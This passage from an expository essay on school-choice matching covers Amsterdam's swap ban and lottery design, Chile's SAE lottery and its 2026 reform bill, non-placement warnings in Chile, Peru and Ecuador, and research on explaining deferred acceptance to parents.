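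Piet has moved from his second choice to his first by falsely ranking B above C, and Henk has dropped to his last. Without swaps, the same false list would have left Piet at B, so the ban on swaps helps make honest ranking safe. Once swaps are allowed, a child can trade a place at a popular school even if he doesn't want to go there, while a place at an unpopular school has no trading value. Piet would be gambling, because he wouldn't know the lottery numbers when he wrote his list, but every family would face the same temptation to rank falsely. Gautier and colleagues warn that the extra pressure on popular schools could make the final assignment worse.

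### In court

In its statement, OSVO called the parents' question understandable and gave two reasons for refusing to allow swaps. Swaps would bypass the waiting lists, and they could let the strongest prevail, presumably meaning the parents best able to find a partner and agree on a trade. OSVO did not mention the economists' main concern, which was that swaps would reward false rankings.

More than thirty parents took OSVO to court that summer. They asked the court to treat the first year of the new system as a trial and forbid swaps only from the following year. The request was clever because families had already submitted their 2015 lists, so no ruling could change how they had ranked schools. The judge refused on the grounds that swaps would harm pupils who were higher on the waiting lists, that the rules had been clear, and that allowing swaps once would make the system unusable in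 later years. The last reason counters the parents' argument, since families who had seen one exception would have reason to expect another.

OSVO also adopted rules for an independent committee to handle individual parents' questions, complaints and objections about the results (*Reglement Onafhankelijk Commissie Matching Amsterdam*).

Of the 1,949 pupils who missed their first choice, 739 could have moved up their lists by trading places in pairs or longer chains, including 614 who would have reached their first choice. These figures assume that everyone ranked schools honestly. The economists thought this reasonable because families had been told in several ways that honest ranking was best, although in Israel a fair number of applicants misreported their preferences despite the same advice.

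### One lottery or many

Amsterdam could eliminate nearly all these swaps without giving up strategy-proofness by giving each pupil a single lottery number that applies at every school. If no school had priorities, pupils would in effect choose in order of their numbers. Nobody would want to swap with a pupil who chose later, because they could have chosen that pupil's school themselves. With priorities, a few pupils might still want to swap, perhaps two or three a year.

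Gautier and colleagues ran the 2015 lists through both versions 1,000 times each, with new lottery numbers every time.

| Share of pupils placed | Separate lotteries | One lottery |
|---|---|---|
| At their first choice | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| In their top three | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| In their top five | 98.5% | 97.4% |
| At random, because every school on their list was full | 0.9% | 1.6% |

When each school runs a separate lottery, a pupil who loses at one popular school gets a fresh chance at the next and may displace somebody who ranked that school first. A single lottery makes this less common because pupils keep the same number at every school, so more of them get their first choice. However, the pupils with the worst numbers are more likely to get a school far down their lists or none of the schools they listed. Both effects were largest for pupils heading for the pre-university track, where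 demand was concentrated on a few schools. Their chance of getting their first choice rose from 62% to 81%, and their chance of a random placement rose from 0.8% to 2.2%.

OSVO first responded to the protests by deciding, in October 2015, to go back to a draw at each school, followed by a match for the 500 or so children who lost. A group of parents started a petition against this, which had 1,200 signatures by 11 November. In a position paper, *Geen loting, maar aangepaste matching voor middelbare scholen in Amsterdam* (2015), they argued for keeping deferred acceptance but with a single lottery. They said that draws at each school would encourage families to choose strategically again, and that many of the problems blamed on the algorithm had other causes. For example, staff had entered fifty children wrongly in the registration system, and families with longer lists to fill had overcrowded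 the schools' open days.

A broad majority of the city council also wanted to keep matching. On 27 November OSVO gave way and adopted the single lottery for 2016.

### Strategy returns, and the cutoffs disappear

The settlement lasted about three years. In 2019, after complaints and legal appeals from families whose children had been placed low on their lists, the city introduced a placement guarantee. It also came to honour priority only at a pupil's first choice. Van der Klaauw and Oosterbeek (2020) point out in *Suggesties voor aanpassingen*, a note requested by an OSVO board member, that these two changes let families gain from strategic ranking again. With priority limited to the first choice, a child who has priority at her second-favourite school loses it by ranking honestly. Guaranteeing a place at one of the listed schools presumably rewards families for listing only popular ones,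 because the system then has to find room at one of them.

The city did not publicise this widely, and people learned how to exploit it by word of mouth. The school boards responded by no longer releasing anonymised preference lists or each school's cutoff, which parents had used to estimate their chances. Around the same time, New York was starting to publish more.

In *Modeling Strategic Risk in School Choice*, Tasnim, Verhagen and colleagues (2025) tested whether hiding the odds discourages strategic ranking. They gave hypothetical choices to 140 parents who were about to take part in Amsterdam's 2025 round, using odds from past Amsterdam placement data. The study used a version of the manipulable rank-minimising mechanism, which picks the assignment with the lowest total of ranks, rather than deferred acceptance.

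Parents in the survey were told to suppose that they preferred school A, then B, then C, and that misreporting their preferences might help. They chose among three ready-made lists. The honest list was A, B, C. The mildly strategic list replaced C with X, an oversubscribed school they didn't really want, and the aggressive list was A, X, Y, where Y was another such school. Under this mechanism, adding popular schools lower down can improve a child's chance at the top of the list, because placing her at one of them would take a seat that other children want. But she could also end up with no place at all. Every parent chose three times, first without any odds, then with realistic odds under which misreporting was risky and gained little, and finally with the aggressive list's chance of school A raised artificially to 90%.

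| What parents saw | Honest | Mild strategy | Aggressive strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No odds | 80% | 14% | 6% |
| Realistic odds | 57% | 38% | 4% |
| Odds favouring the aggressive list | 40% | 21% | 39% |

Tasnim and colleagues conclude that openness about risk may deter harmful manipulation, but their figures give this little support. When parents saw realistic odds, the share who ranked schools honestly fell by 23 percentage points, even though ranking strategically offered little benefit. Only about two fewer parents chose the aggressive list. All the parents saw the scenarios in the same order, so some of the change may come from being asked again after a hint that misreporting could help them.

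The study is more convincing on caution. Even with a 90% chance of the best school on offer, about 60% of parents turned the aggressive list down. Tasnim and colleagues describe each list's appeal to a parent as

α × (chance of the top school) + (1 − α) × (chance of getting any place),

where a parent with a low α cares mostly about avoiding non-placement. In their estimates, parents of children applying to the more competitive tracks tended to have a lower α, but this difference was not statistically significant. The formula fitted the choices much better than two standard theories of risk, although that was a low bar, since as fitted here those theories did no better than picking one of the three lists at random.

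The sample leaned towards well-off parents who had attended information sessions about the match, and the findings apply to a rule that families could manipulate. When honest ranking is safe, publishing the odds cannot help families gain by ranking strategically. In Amsterdam after 2019 it could, so the boards had a real reason for secrecy. Restoring a rule that families could not exploit was another remedy.

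### What an explanation can answer

Some parents in San Francisco and Amsterdam did not understand the matching rule, some understood it and thought it unfair, and some were really objecting to a shortage of good schools. These complaints were often mixed, and officials tended to answer all of them with more information.

When parents misunderstand the assignment process, the right response is to give them information. A San Francisco parent who thinks assignment is pure chance, or that listing only two schools improves her odds, is factually wrong, and a clear explanation from a source she trusts could correct her. She might not change what she does, but the district could at least give her an accurate answer.

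Amsterdam's petitioners correctly accepted that families could not swap school places after the match. They said the judge had understood the reason well, but that it was hard to explain to parents and children. Understanding the rule helped them see which part was worth changing, and they asked for a different lottery, which made the explanation largely unnecessary.

Other objections remain even when people understand the algorithm. Wouter Hulsbergen, an Amsterdam physicist, knew how deferred acceptance worked and thought the city had chosen badly. He saw little value in stability, the guarantee that nobody loses a seat to a child with lower priority, when a lottery had generated the schools' preferences. In *Reducing the role of random numbers in matching algorithms for school admission* (2016), he proposed an algorithm that sends pupils to a school lower on their list if they are certain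 of a place there, so that the lottery decides less. In one simulation with 1,000 invented pupils, the average placement was choice 1.5, compared with 2.2 under deferred acceptance with one lottery. His algorithm is not strategy-proof, but he argued that it was worth having anyway. People can disagree with him about that trade-off, but explaining deferred acceptance again would not answer his objection. The choice between one lottery and many also involves a trade-off, because a single lottery gives more pupils their first choice but leaves more with very bad results. Opponents in Chile went further and disputed whether a lottery should decide at all.

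Explaining a matching algorithm does not add places at popular schools. In 2015 Amsterdam's popular schools had 998 too few places to give everyone their first choice, so no algorithm could have done so for more than about 87% of pupils. That shortage accounts for roughly half of the 1,949 pupils who missed their first choice that year. Under a single lottery, which gives more pupils their first choice, it would have accounted for about three-quarters of those who missed out. Five years later, van der Klaauw and Oosterbeek still reported a shortage of around 1,000 places every year. Honest lists at least show where more places are needed, which is one of the better arguments for a strategy-proof rule.

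In San Francisco, families could rank only existing schools. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted good programmes in low-resource neighbourhoods, so that children would not have to leave their communities to find them. Robertson and Salehi point out that a ranked list cannot express this request. Families' rankings can even weaken the case for it, because a family that ranks a distant school first is recorded as wanting to leave, and the local school looks unpopular. Robertson and colleagues observe that directing resources to schools with few applicants can be politically difficult.

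## Chile's national system and the campaign against its lottery

In Chile, the dispute is about whether a lottery should decide school places at all, rather than whether a child should have one lottery number or several, as in Amsterdam. Since 2016, the national Sistema de Admisión Escolar (SAE) has gradually taken over admissions to public schools and publicly subsidized private schools. Critics call it the *tómbola*, Spanish for a raffle. In June 2026 the government sent Congress a bill that would let oversubscribed schools choose some of their pupils.

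Chile already provided several things that families elsewhere had to fight for. The law requires officials to publish the data and the algorithm. Families can list as many schools as they like, and the application website warns those whose lists look too risky. Even so, the lower house of Congress passed the bill by about four votes to one.

### What the law forbids and what the algorithm does

Before the SAE, Chilean families applied to schools one at a time, and each school set its own admission criteria. In the public lecture *AI Supported Digital School Choice*, Neilson (2026), an economist who has worked on school-choice systems for a decade, says popular schools used test scores, interviews and their own discretion to screen out disadvantaged applicants. Escobar Salce (2023) found strong evidence that subsidised private schools selected their pupils, and estimated that this explained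 up to 20% of their advantage in results over public schools.

The School Inclusion Law of 2015 made four large changes, as Neilson summarises it. It banned publicly funded schools from selecting pupils by tests, interviews or information about their parents. It began phasing out the top-up fees that subsidised private schools charged, and required those schools to become non-profit. It also created a central system that assigns pupils by deferred acceptance and gives vulnerable pupils priority.

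Only the last change involves an algorithm, and the algorithm doesn't require a lottery. Deferred acceptance needs a ranking of each school's applicants, and it works the same way whether that ranking comes from exam marks, sibling priority or random numbers. New York's selective schools used the algorithm for years while ranking applicants mainly by grades, test scores and attendance. Chile relies heavily on random numbers because the law bans most other ways of ranking applicants.

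Suppose 100 children rank a school first, it has 40 places, and 10 of the children have siblings there. The siblings get in, and the other 90 compete for 30 places. A lottery gives each of them a one-in-three chance. If the school ranked them by marks instead, the 30 with the best marks would be certain to get in. In both cases, the algorithm works the same way and 60 children miss out. Critics of the *tómbola* are therefore objecting to how the system orders a school's applicants, and they could get what they want without replacing deferred acceptance.

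### Priorities, quotas and the draw

The SAE started in 2016 in Magallanes, in the far south, with 3,436 pupils, and reached all 16 regions in 2019. Kutscher, Nath and Urzúa (2020), in *Centralized Admission Systems and School Segregation*, call it the largest school-admission reform to date. More than 274,000 pupils had applied to over 6,400 schools by the time the system's designers, Correa, Epstein and colleagues, published *School Choice in Chile* (2022). The system covers every grade from pre-kindergarten to the end of secondary school.

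*Designing Smart School Choice Recommendations* (Lepe, 2025) sets out the priorities. Children already at a school come first, followed by children with siblings there, children of its staff, and former pupils. Schools also reserve places for pupils with disabilities, pupils from poor families, and pupils with high academic achievement. Living nearby gives no priority. The ministry runs the tie-breaking lottery by family, which gives siblings who apply together a better chance of getting into the same school.

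The ministry draws the lottery numbers in October, after families have submitted their lists, so families can't adjust their lists in response to a bad number, as parents in New York can. They don't need to know their numbers when choosing schools, because the lists have no length limit.

| Year | Regions | Applicants | Got first choice | Got one of top three | Got no listed school |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
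| 2017 | 5 | 76,821 | 58.9% | 83.6% | 8.7% |
| 2019 | 16 | 483,070 | 52.0% | 79.6% | 10.4% |
| 2021 | 16 | 461,223 | 54.1% | 82.2% | 8.5% |
| 2023 | 16 | 536,353 | 48.1% | 79.6% | 8.1% |

Pupils who get no place in the main round, or who turn down their offer, can apply again in November for the remaining places. If every school on the second list is full, the ministry assigns the child to the nearest school with a free place within 17 kilometres. From January, families can ask schools for places in person on a first-come, first-served basis. This is the only stage that runs without the algorithm, and it presumably favours parents who have time to queue.

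Anyone can request the original algorithm from the ministry, and a version is available online. Lepe used the public data to simulate a change to the whole system, which few outsiders could have done in New York or San Francisco. In 2021 the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez and Chile's Council for Transparency began investigating how many state agencies used algorithms to make decisions, according to OECD OPSI, the OECD's observatory of public-sector innovation. They then worked on an algorithmic transparency standard for the whole administration.

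Publishing code and data helps researchers and journalists check a system, but it does little to help a parent judge whether the four schools on a child's list are enough.

### What families believed about their chances

Three of the economists who studied New Haven's manipulable mechanism, or its replacement, found a similar problem in Chile, where families can safely rank schools honestly. For *Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice* (Arteaga, Kapor and colleagues, 2021), the Chilean government surveyed families in 2020, after they had applied but before they knew their results, and 48,929 applicants completed the survey.

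Among applicants with any risk of not being placed, families overestimated their chance of placement by an average of 32 percentage points. Families with almost no chance believed, on average, that their chance was nearly 70%.

Under a strategy-proof mechanism, a family's belief about its chances of admission shouldn't affect how it ranks schools, but it does affect when the family stops looking for more. Getting to know a school takes visits, phone calls and reading. Only 17% of respondents said they knew a randomly chosen nearby school well, compared with 64% for their first choice. The most common reason respondents gave for not adding more schools, at 35%, was that they expected to get into one already on their list. Another 30% said there were no more schools around.

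Arteaga and colleagues compare this to a job search. Each extra school takes effort to find, and is useful only if the child doesn't get into any school the parent prefers. A parent who thinks that is unlikely will sensibly stop searching early, but if the parent is wrong, the child may end up without a place. Families cared about getting a place. Only 12% said they would be at least somewhat satisfied with no placement, while 69% said they would be satisfied with the last school on their list.

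### Warnings before the deadline

Since 2017, the Chilean application platform has warned families when an applicant has a high risk of getting none of the schools on their list. The risk depends on what everyone else submits, so officials predict it by combining data from earlier years with the applications already received in the current round. If the predicted risk is 30% or more, the family gets a pop-up on the platform and a text message.

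Families with a predicted risk of 31% are much like those with a risk of 29%, but only the first group sees the warning, so a sudden difference in behaviour between the two is probably due to it. Using data from 2018 to 2020, Arteaga and colleagues estimate that the warning caused 21.6% of families near the 30% threshold to add schools. Those who did so reduced their non-placement risk by an average of 15.5 percentage points, or 58%.

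The 58% applies only to the families who responded. The average reduction among everyone near the threshold who saw a warning is about 3.3 points (21.6% of 15.5). That is still a good result for a pop-up. In a review of 241 similarly light interventions, only three led a larger share of people to act.

The extra schools seem to have been worth adding. Most of the additional placements were at schools with spare places, so these children mostly didn't displace others. Families who had seen a warning were no less likely to enrol at the school they were assigned. Families who had added schools enrolled at schools that raised test scores by 0.10 standard deviations more, a modest improvement. The effects were large for both richer and poorer families.

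Arteaga and colleagues also tested which part of the message mattered. Messages that encouraged families to add schools but gave no information about risk had no effect. Warnings about an applicant's own risk worked better than warnings about the general level of risk. When a platform forced applicants to add schools without explaining why, few of them enrolled at the school they were assigned.

The warnings changed families' beliefs about their chances and improved their lists. They didn't teach families how deferred acceptance works, and the researchers did not report whether families trusted the system more afterwards. New York's admission-chance tool gives a similar forecast for each school separately, while Chile's warning covers the whole list, which is closer to what a family needs when deciding whether to stop adding schools.

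In 2020, officials in New Haven, which had adopted deferred acceptance but still capped lists, emailed warnings with a link to a simulator. Among applicants close to the risk threshold, 13.8% lengthened their lists in response and cut their risk of non-placement by 42%.

Some of the researchers were evaluating tools they had helped to make. Neilson describes the Chilean tools as developed jointly with the education ministry. The paper thanks developers at ConsiliumBots, Neilson's technology organisation, and notes that at least one author had disclosed potentially relevant relationships. The threshold design gives researchers less room to find the result they hoped for than a simple before-and-after comparison would, but an evaluation by people with no stake in the tools would still be valuable.

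Nearly four in five families who saw a warning did not respond. In a paper published by ConsiliumBots, Lepe proposes offering children who would otherwise go unplaced a guaranteed place at a nearby school they hadn't listed. The offer would be voluntary, and the system would choose the school using other families' preferences. In simulations, this cut the number of unplaced children in the main round by up to half. It would help families who never read the warnings, though some might not want the school.

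*Digital School Profiles, Demand, and Equity in Centralized School Choice* (Allende, Neilson and Ochoa, 2025) reports an experiment in giving families better information about schools. The official website added profiles with photos and videos for about 600 randomly chosen schools. These schools gained an average of about three extra pupils each, and the profiles closed about 30% of the gap between poor and better-off families' applications.

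### Peru and Ecuador

In *Replicating at Scale* (2025), Arteaga, Elacqua and colleagues took the warnings to Tacna in Peru and Manta in Ecuador, where the authorities were trying centralised school choice for the first time. Both places used deferred acceptance with unlimited lists. In Peru, officials hoped to end a system in which parents queued for days outside popular schools and some reportedly paid bribes. Ecuador had used the address on each family's electricity bill to assign children to the nearest school, which gave parents a reason to obtain bills from areas near the best schools.

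In Tacna in 2022, as in Chile, only families with a predicted non-placement risk above 30% received a warning, and the effect on their lists was almost the same size as in Chile. The researchers gave some families only a report on their risk, and gave others the report and a list of ten nearby schools they had not included. Among Peruvian families who opened the report, about 24% of those who saw the list added one of the ten schools, compared with 14% of those who did not see it. The list also reduced non-placement risk by 3 percentage points from 37.6%, a relative fall of 8%. Neilson's lecture gives a larger figure for Peru, a fall of 8 to 12 percentage points.

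In Manta, the list of schools made no detectable difference. Because of implementation problems, WhatsApp messages reached only 22% of the intended families, and unlike in Peru, there was no separate warning message. Most families in the trial never opened the report. Manta also had fewer schools to discover. Of the families who added a school without seeing the list, 86% picked one that was on it, so the list would have given them little new information.

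The Ecuadorian trial is limited evidence against warnings because it didn't test what would happen without them. Every family was supposed to receive a report that included a warning, and chance decided only whether the report also included suggestions. The trial shows that suggestions didn't help much there when most families barely received them.

The surveys in both countries found a more basic misunderstanding that could make any warning less effective. About three-quarters of respondents in Ecuador and 79% in Peru wrongly thought that adding schools to a list would reduce the child's chance at the first choice. A parent who believes this will see advice to add schools as a trade-off, although under deferred acceptance adding schools does not lower that chance.

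In another question, parents had to imagine finding a school they liked more than their first choice, with 100 applicants for 30 places. They should rank it first, but 73% in Ecuador and 78% in Peru said they would put it lower or leave it out. Only about a third of families answered the surveys. The system was new to all of them, so Chilean parents with years of experience may do better.

### The bill

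The *tómbola* had opponents in Congress well before 2026. Natalia Romero, a member of the lower house, welcomed the ministry's earlier promise to change the system and asked for academic merit and distance from home to count (24 Horas, *Diputada Romero celebra fin de la “tómbola”*, 2024).

In early June 2026, after President José Antonio Kast announced a reform, a ministry document put the share of first-year secondary pupils placed by lottery at 68%, according to T13's *Fin de la “tómbola”* (2026). The lottery only chooses among children who applied to the same school and have equal priority there, so these pupils were placed at schools they had applied to, not at random ones. A child can win a place at her favourite school by lottery, and across all grades in 2023 almost half of applicants got their first choice. Still, the 68% figure shows that chance matters a great deal in the grade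 where Chilean pupils start secondary school.

The bill reached Congress on 24 June. According to La Prensa Austral's *¿Se acaba la tómbola?* (2026), oversubscribed schools could opt for "mutual choice" and apply their own criteria, including academic merit. Schools that did not opt in would keep the lottery, or *tómbola*. The bill would therefore reduce the use of the lottery without abolishing it, although the government spoke of leaving behind a model that "depends exclusively on chance".

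On 5 August the Chamber of Deputies approved the bill by 111 votes to 28, with one abstention. Under the bill, schools using mutual choice would fill some of their places by their own criteria before the lottery ran. In La Prensa Austral's *Cámara de Diputados aprobó la reforma al Sistema de Admisión Escolar* (2026), the education minister, María Paz Arzola, said that ten years of the system had produced many accounts of applicants whose merit went unrecognised. She also said the system had weakened schools with a distinctive educational mission, because they could not admit pupils in a way that fitted that mission.

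The Senate's education committee took up the bill in late September and approved it in general terms in October, which sent it to the full Senate. *Reforma al Sistema de Admisión Escolar (SAE) avanza en el Congreso* (Carmona, 2026) reports that the under-secretary for education, Daniel Rodríguez, said the government "trusts schools and protects their autonomy" and wanted to improve the existing system, not eliminate it. Families would still apply through the central platform, and the bill includes what El Pingüino's *Sistema de Admisión Escolar* (2026) calls strict safeguards for inclusion.

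How much changes for families depends partly on whether they can still safely rank schools in their true order. They can if each school's ranking of applicants feeds into the same run of deferred acceptance. If mutual choice becomes a separate earlier round with binding offers, a family might have to decide whether to take a safe offer or wait for a better one. Schools could also start favouring applicants who rank them first, which would bring back the main problem with the Boston mechanism.

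The version of the reform that the Chamber passed bars schools from "arbitrary" selection, according to CNN Chile's *Cámara aprobó reforma al Sistema de Admisión Escolar* (2026). That rule is harder to enforce than a ban on tests and interviews. An auditor can check a lottery by rerunning the algorithm with the same numbers, but to check mutual choice, they would have to examine each school's criteria and how its staff applied them to each child.

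### Poorer pupils, and schools that left

Neilson's lecture provides the most direct evidence on how the SAE affected poorer children. Before the SAE, the share of pupils whom the state classes as vulnerable was 17 percentage points lower at oversubscribed schools than at others. Using the system's staggered rollout across regions, Neilson estimated that the SAE had narrowed this gap by about 6 points, or a third, seven years after it reached a region.

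The improvement was slow, partly because each year's new pupils replace only some of the old ones. The gap widened by 3 points in the first year and took three more years to fall below its level before the system, so an evaluation after two years would have found no improvement.

Neilson concludes that ending selection at popular schools let more poor pupils in, but the estimate doesn't quite show this. The ban on selection applied across the country, and the comparison relies on when each region got the central system, so it measures the effect of central assignment, including the priority for vulnerable pupils, on top of the ban. A plausible explanation is that the ban alone was hard to enforce while schools still handled their own applications. If so, letting schools choose again could undo some of the gain, even if the rules included safeguards.

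Some schools avoided the new rules by giving up their subsidies and becoming fully private. Neilson counts 37 such conversions from 2006 to 2015 and 144 from 2016 to 2019, including 95 in 2018. After that they almost stopped. Fully private schools' market share rose nationally from 7.5% in 2010 to 10.6% in 2025. In the Santiago region it rose from 12.0% to 16.2%, and in Magallanes it doubled to 15.1%.

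The lottery can't be blamed for all of this, because the same law also took away fees and profits, and losing either would give an owner a reason to leave. Private schooling may also have grown as families became richer. But the exits support part of the government's case, since a school that leaves the system is closed to poor families altogether. Neilson finds no overall effect once private schools are included, and attributes this to gains inside the system offsetting losses outside it. The balance varies by region, and the gains lasted where families had few private schools to move to.

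In Chile, as in San Francisco, an assignment rule can do little about where people live or what they want. *Navigating Centralized Admissions*, a study of segregation in Chile, cites earlier research in which disadvantaged families gave more weight to distance and less to school quality than richer families did. With limited school transport, a poor child's priority at a good school across the city may be of little use.

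### Merit, chance and misunderstanding

No survey appears to have asked opponents of the *tómbola* whether they understand how it works, so it is not known how much of the opposition rests on misunderstanding, though some clearly does. The system starts from each family's list and applies several priorities before any draw, and a school with room for every applicant holds no draw. The nickname wrongly suggests that children are drawn from a drum and sent to random schools. The claim that the system depends exclusively on chance is false for the same reasons, and it also overlooks the places already reserved for high achievers.

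Families who overestimate their chances may judge the lottery too harshly. A parent who thinks her child has a 70% chance of a place, when the real chance is close to zero, will probably feel cheated by the result. She may blame the lottery even if the real causes were that she listed too few schools and there were not enough places. This is a guess, since the studies of the warnings did not measure anger or trust, but giving families accurate odds early might soften some complaints.

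However, even a perfect explanation would not remove the main objection. Suppose two 14-year-olds apply to the same school with equal priority. One has worked hard for years and has excellent marks, the other hasn't, and the second draws the better lottery number. The algorithm has done exactly what the law intended. Someone who thinks effort should count will object more strongly after learning how the rule works, because they will see that nobody made a mistake. When Senator Cristián Vial called for merit to be restored (Ormazábal (2026), in *Senador Vial respalda reforma al Sistema de Admisión Escolar*), he disagreed with the rule and didn't need a clearer explanation of it. The same is true of Romero, who wants distance to count, and of the minister, who thinks schools should be able to admit pupils who suit their mission.

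There are good arguments for the lottery. It treats equal claims equally, and neither private tutoring nor a well-connected parent can improve a child's number. Marks partly reflect a child's home background, and before 2016 Chilean schools used their freedom to choose students in ways that kept poor children out. Critics of the lottery usually reply that a talented child from a poor family also loses when marks count for little, because studying may be the only advantage that child can earn. Chile already has one compromise, a quota for high achievers, but the bill's supporters want to go much further.

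The answer may also depend on a child's age. The ministry's 68% comes from the first year of secondary school, when applicants have years of marks and the case for selecting on merit is strongest. The SAE also places four-year-olds in pre-kindergarten. They have no marks, so a school that selected among them would largely be judging their parents.

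## Experiments on how to explain a matching algorithm

Many parents surveyed in Peru and Ecuador thought that adding schools to their list would hurt their child's chance of getting into the first choice. A better explanation of deferred acceptance might correct this belief, but it isn't obvious what to explain. An authority can describe the algorithm's steps, or it can tell families that those steps make it safe to rank schools honestly.

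Authorities often describe a matching algorithm's steps but assert its properties without explaining them. In a video by the company that supplies software for the American residency match, a small example shows hospitals being crossed off each applicant's list and highlights the current provisional matches. Gonczarowski and colleagues note that the video's introduction used to mention the Nobel Prize awarded for research on the algorithm and advise applicants to rank hospitals in their true order of preference, but it didn't explain why honest ranking was safe.

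### Following the steps without seeing the guarantee

Gonczarowski, Heffetz, Ishai and Thomas (2024) compared five explanations in an experiment with 542 people. The first was the traditional round-by-round description of deferred acceptance. The second described the same mechanism through the applicant's menu, the schools she could get into. The third mentioned the menu but didn't explain how to calculate it. The fourth stated strategy-proofness roughly as a textbook would, and the fifth gave almost no information, as a benchmark.

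The researchers tested separately whether participants could work out the mechanism's results and whether they understood strategy-proofness. Most people who learned the traditional description could calculate their own result, but they scored only two percentage points higher on strategy-proofness than people who had been told almost nothing.

To work out a result, Ana's parents need to follow the algorithm for one set of lists. To check that she can't do better with a false list, they would have to run it again for each of the other five complete lists she could submit, and repeat this for every combination of lists that Ben and Cal might submit. Each child has six possible complete lists, so checking every case for three children and three schools takes 216 runs. Mathematicians have a proof that makes these runs unnecessary, but the round-by-round description gives parents no hint of it.

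### Ana's menu, step by step

The menu description reaches the same result by another route. In the original example, X takes Ben before Ana before Cal, and Y takes Ana before Cal before Ben. Ben ranks X, Y, Z and Cal ranks Y, X, Z. Ana's result comes from three steps:

1. Leave Ana out, and run deferred acceptance for Ben and Cal with the schools making the offers. X offers its seat to Ben. Y would have preferred Ana, but she is absent, so it offers its seat to Cal. Both boys now hold their favourite school and turn down Z, which stays empty.
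2. At each school, check whether Ana has higher priority than the pupil who holds the seat. Ben beats her at X. She beats Cal at Y, and nobody holds the seat at Z. Her menu is therefore Y and Z.
3. Give Ana whichever of Y and Z she ranked higher.

The algorithm does not use Ana's own list until the third step. The whole argument for honest ranking therefore fits in one sentence: nothing she writes can add X to the menu or remove Y from it, and an honest list gets her the school she likes best on it.

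It also accounts for every result she could get under deferred acceptance. She gets Y if she ranks Y above Z and gets Z otherwise, regardless of where she ranks X.

Cal's seat at Y in the first step is only hypothetical. In the real match Ana takes that seat and Cal goes to Z.

Pupils apply to schools in the real mechanism, but the schools make the offers in the first step of the description because otherwise Ana's menu could include schools she cannot get. In the version of the example with changed priorities, X ranks Cal first, then Ana, then Ben, and Y ranks Ben first, then Ana, then Cal. If Ben and Cal applied, each would get his favourite, Ben at X and Cal at Y. Ana has higher priority than Ben at X and Cal at Y, so the second step would put both schools on her menu. That would be wrong, because applying to either one would set off a chain of applications that pushed her out again. When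 the schools make the offers, X goes to Cal and Y to Ben. Each has higher priority than Ana at his school, so her menu contains only Z, where she ended up before.

The usual description makes the guarantee hard to see because it uses Ana's list from the first round. Her applications displace other children, whose next applications may displace her, so a parent following along can't tell whether a different first choice would have led to a better result for Ana. The menu description works through all these chains of displacement before using Ana's list.

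Every strategy-proof mechanism has some kind of menu description. Hammond proved in 1979 that a mechanism is strategy-proof exactly when each applicant always gets her favourite school from her menu. One can therefore find her menu by testing each school in turn with a list that names only that school. Ana would fail with a list naming only X and succeed with one naming only Y or only Z, so her menu includes Y and Z but not X. This method works for any strategy-proof mechanism, but it requires running the whole match once for each school.

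### Why a light rewording won't do

A theorem rules out adding the menu to the usual description of deferred acceptance. It applies to descriptions that, like the usual one, work out everyone's place, read each applicant's list from the top down, and keep track of little more than one provisional assignment.

Gonczarowski and colleagues prove that if a description of deferred acceptance shows one applicant's menu before using her list, reads the lists from the top down, and assigns everybody, the notes it must keep grow with the square of the number of applicants. With equal numbers of applicants and schools, that is nearly as much as copying out every applicant's full list. A video that crosses off names and highlights the current matches can't hold that much.

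Top trading cycles, the mechanism in which pupils trade their priorities, does allow such a rewording. The order in which loops are removed doesn't affect the result, so Ana's can be left until last. In the original example, Ben and X point to each other, so they leave together. No loop without Ana then remains, and she can complete a loop by pointing to either Y or Z. She gets whichever she prefers, and her list didn't affect which options were left.

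Boston rejected top trading cycles partly because it seemed harder to explain. The district wrote that the algorithm's "behind the scenes mechanized trading" made assignment less transparent (quoted in Gonczarowski and Thomas, 2024). *Structural Complexities of Matching Mechanisms*, the paper that quotes this passage, gives the district some support. It measures how much information it takes to describe how one applicant's list changes another applicant's menu. Deferred acceptance requires about as little as possible, and top trading cycles about as much as possible.

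The mechanism that makes it easier to justify honest ranking also makes it harder to describe the effects of other people's choices. Thayer Morrill and Alvin Roth have since written that perhaps they could have explained the safety of top trading cycles more clearly if they had known the newer proof when advising school districts.

The menu description of deferred acceptance covers one applicant at a time, so it doesn't show parents that the algorithm won't promise the same seat to two children. The round-by-round description does show this. Gonczarowski and colleagues suggest that the omission could affect how far people trust the menu description, but they did not test this.

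### What makes a good strategy obvious

In 2017 Shengwu Li proposed obvious strategy-proofness, a stricter standard than strategy-proofness. When a person is about to depart from the honest strategy, honesty is *obviously* best if the worst result that could follow from keeping to it is at least as good as the best that could follow from departing.

Auctions show what the standard is meant to capture. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. In a clock auction, the price rises until one bidder remains, and the best strategy is to stay in until the price reaches that value. The two are equivalent in theory, but in experiments people quickly work out what to do in the clock auction and keep bidding too much in the sealed one, according to Berlin School of Economics' *Why people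 fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*. Li's explanation is that only the sealed auction requires contingent reasoning, in which a bidder compares her options for each thing the others might do. In the clock auction, she only needs to see that while the price is below her value, dropping out gets her nothing and staying in for the moment can't do worse.

Cal's position shows why deferred acceptance fails the test when everyone submits a list. His true order is Y, X, Z. The worst result he could get from an honest list is Z. If he put X first, the best he could get is X, which would happen if Ben and Ana both wanted to go elsewhere. He prefers X to Z, so honesty isn't obviously best for him. The comparison is unfair because whenever putting X first would get him X, his honest list would get him X or better. But to see that, he has to hold the other children's lists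 fixed while changing his own, then do the same for other lists they might submit.

If every school ranks applicants in the same order, the authority can make deferred acceptance obviously strategy-proof by calling pupils up in that order and letting each choose from the schools that still have places. When schools rank applicants differently, one pupil's options may depend on what another wants, and the other's on what the first wants, so there may be no suitable order in which to call them. Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski proved in 2018 that, except under rare patterns of priorities, no procedure makes deferred acceptance obviously strategy-proof.

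A menu description avoids this problem by changing the explanation without changing the mechanism. Once the menu is fixed, Ana is choosing from a set, so the mechanism as described passes Li's test, though only for her. Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch similarly described a sealed auction to participants as if it were a clock auction, and Gonczarowski and colleagues cite the result as some evidence that such framing can convey strategy-proofness.

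Passing a theorist's test doesn't make a description obvious to everybody. In Li's experiment with four cash prizes, the ordinary description of the rule was already a menu description, since each student got the highest-listed prize still available, but students still misordered many of their lists.

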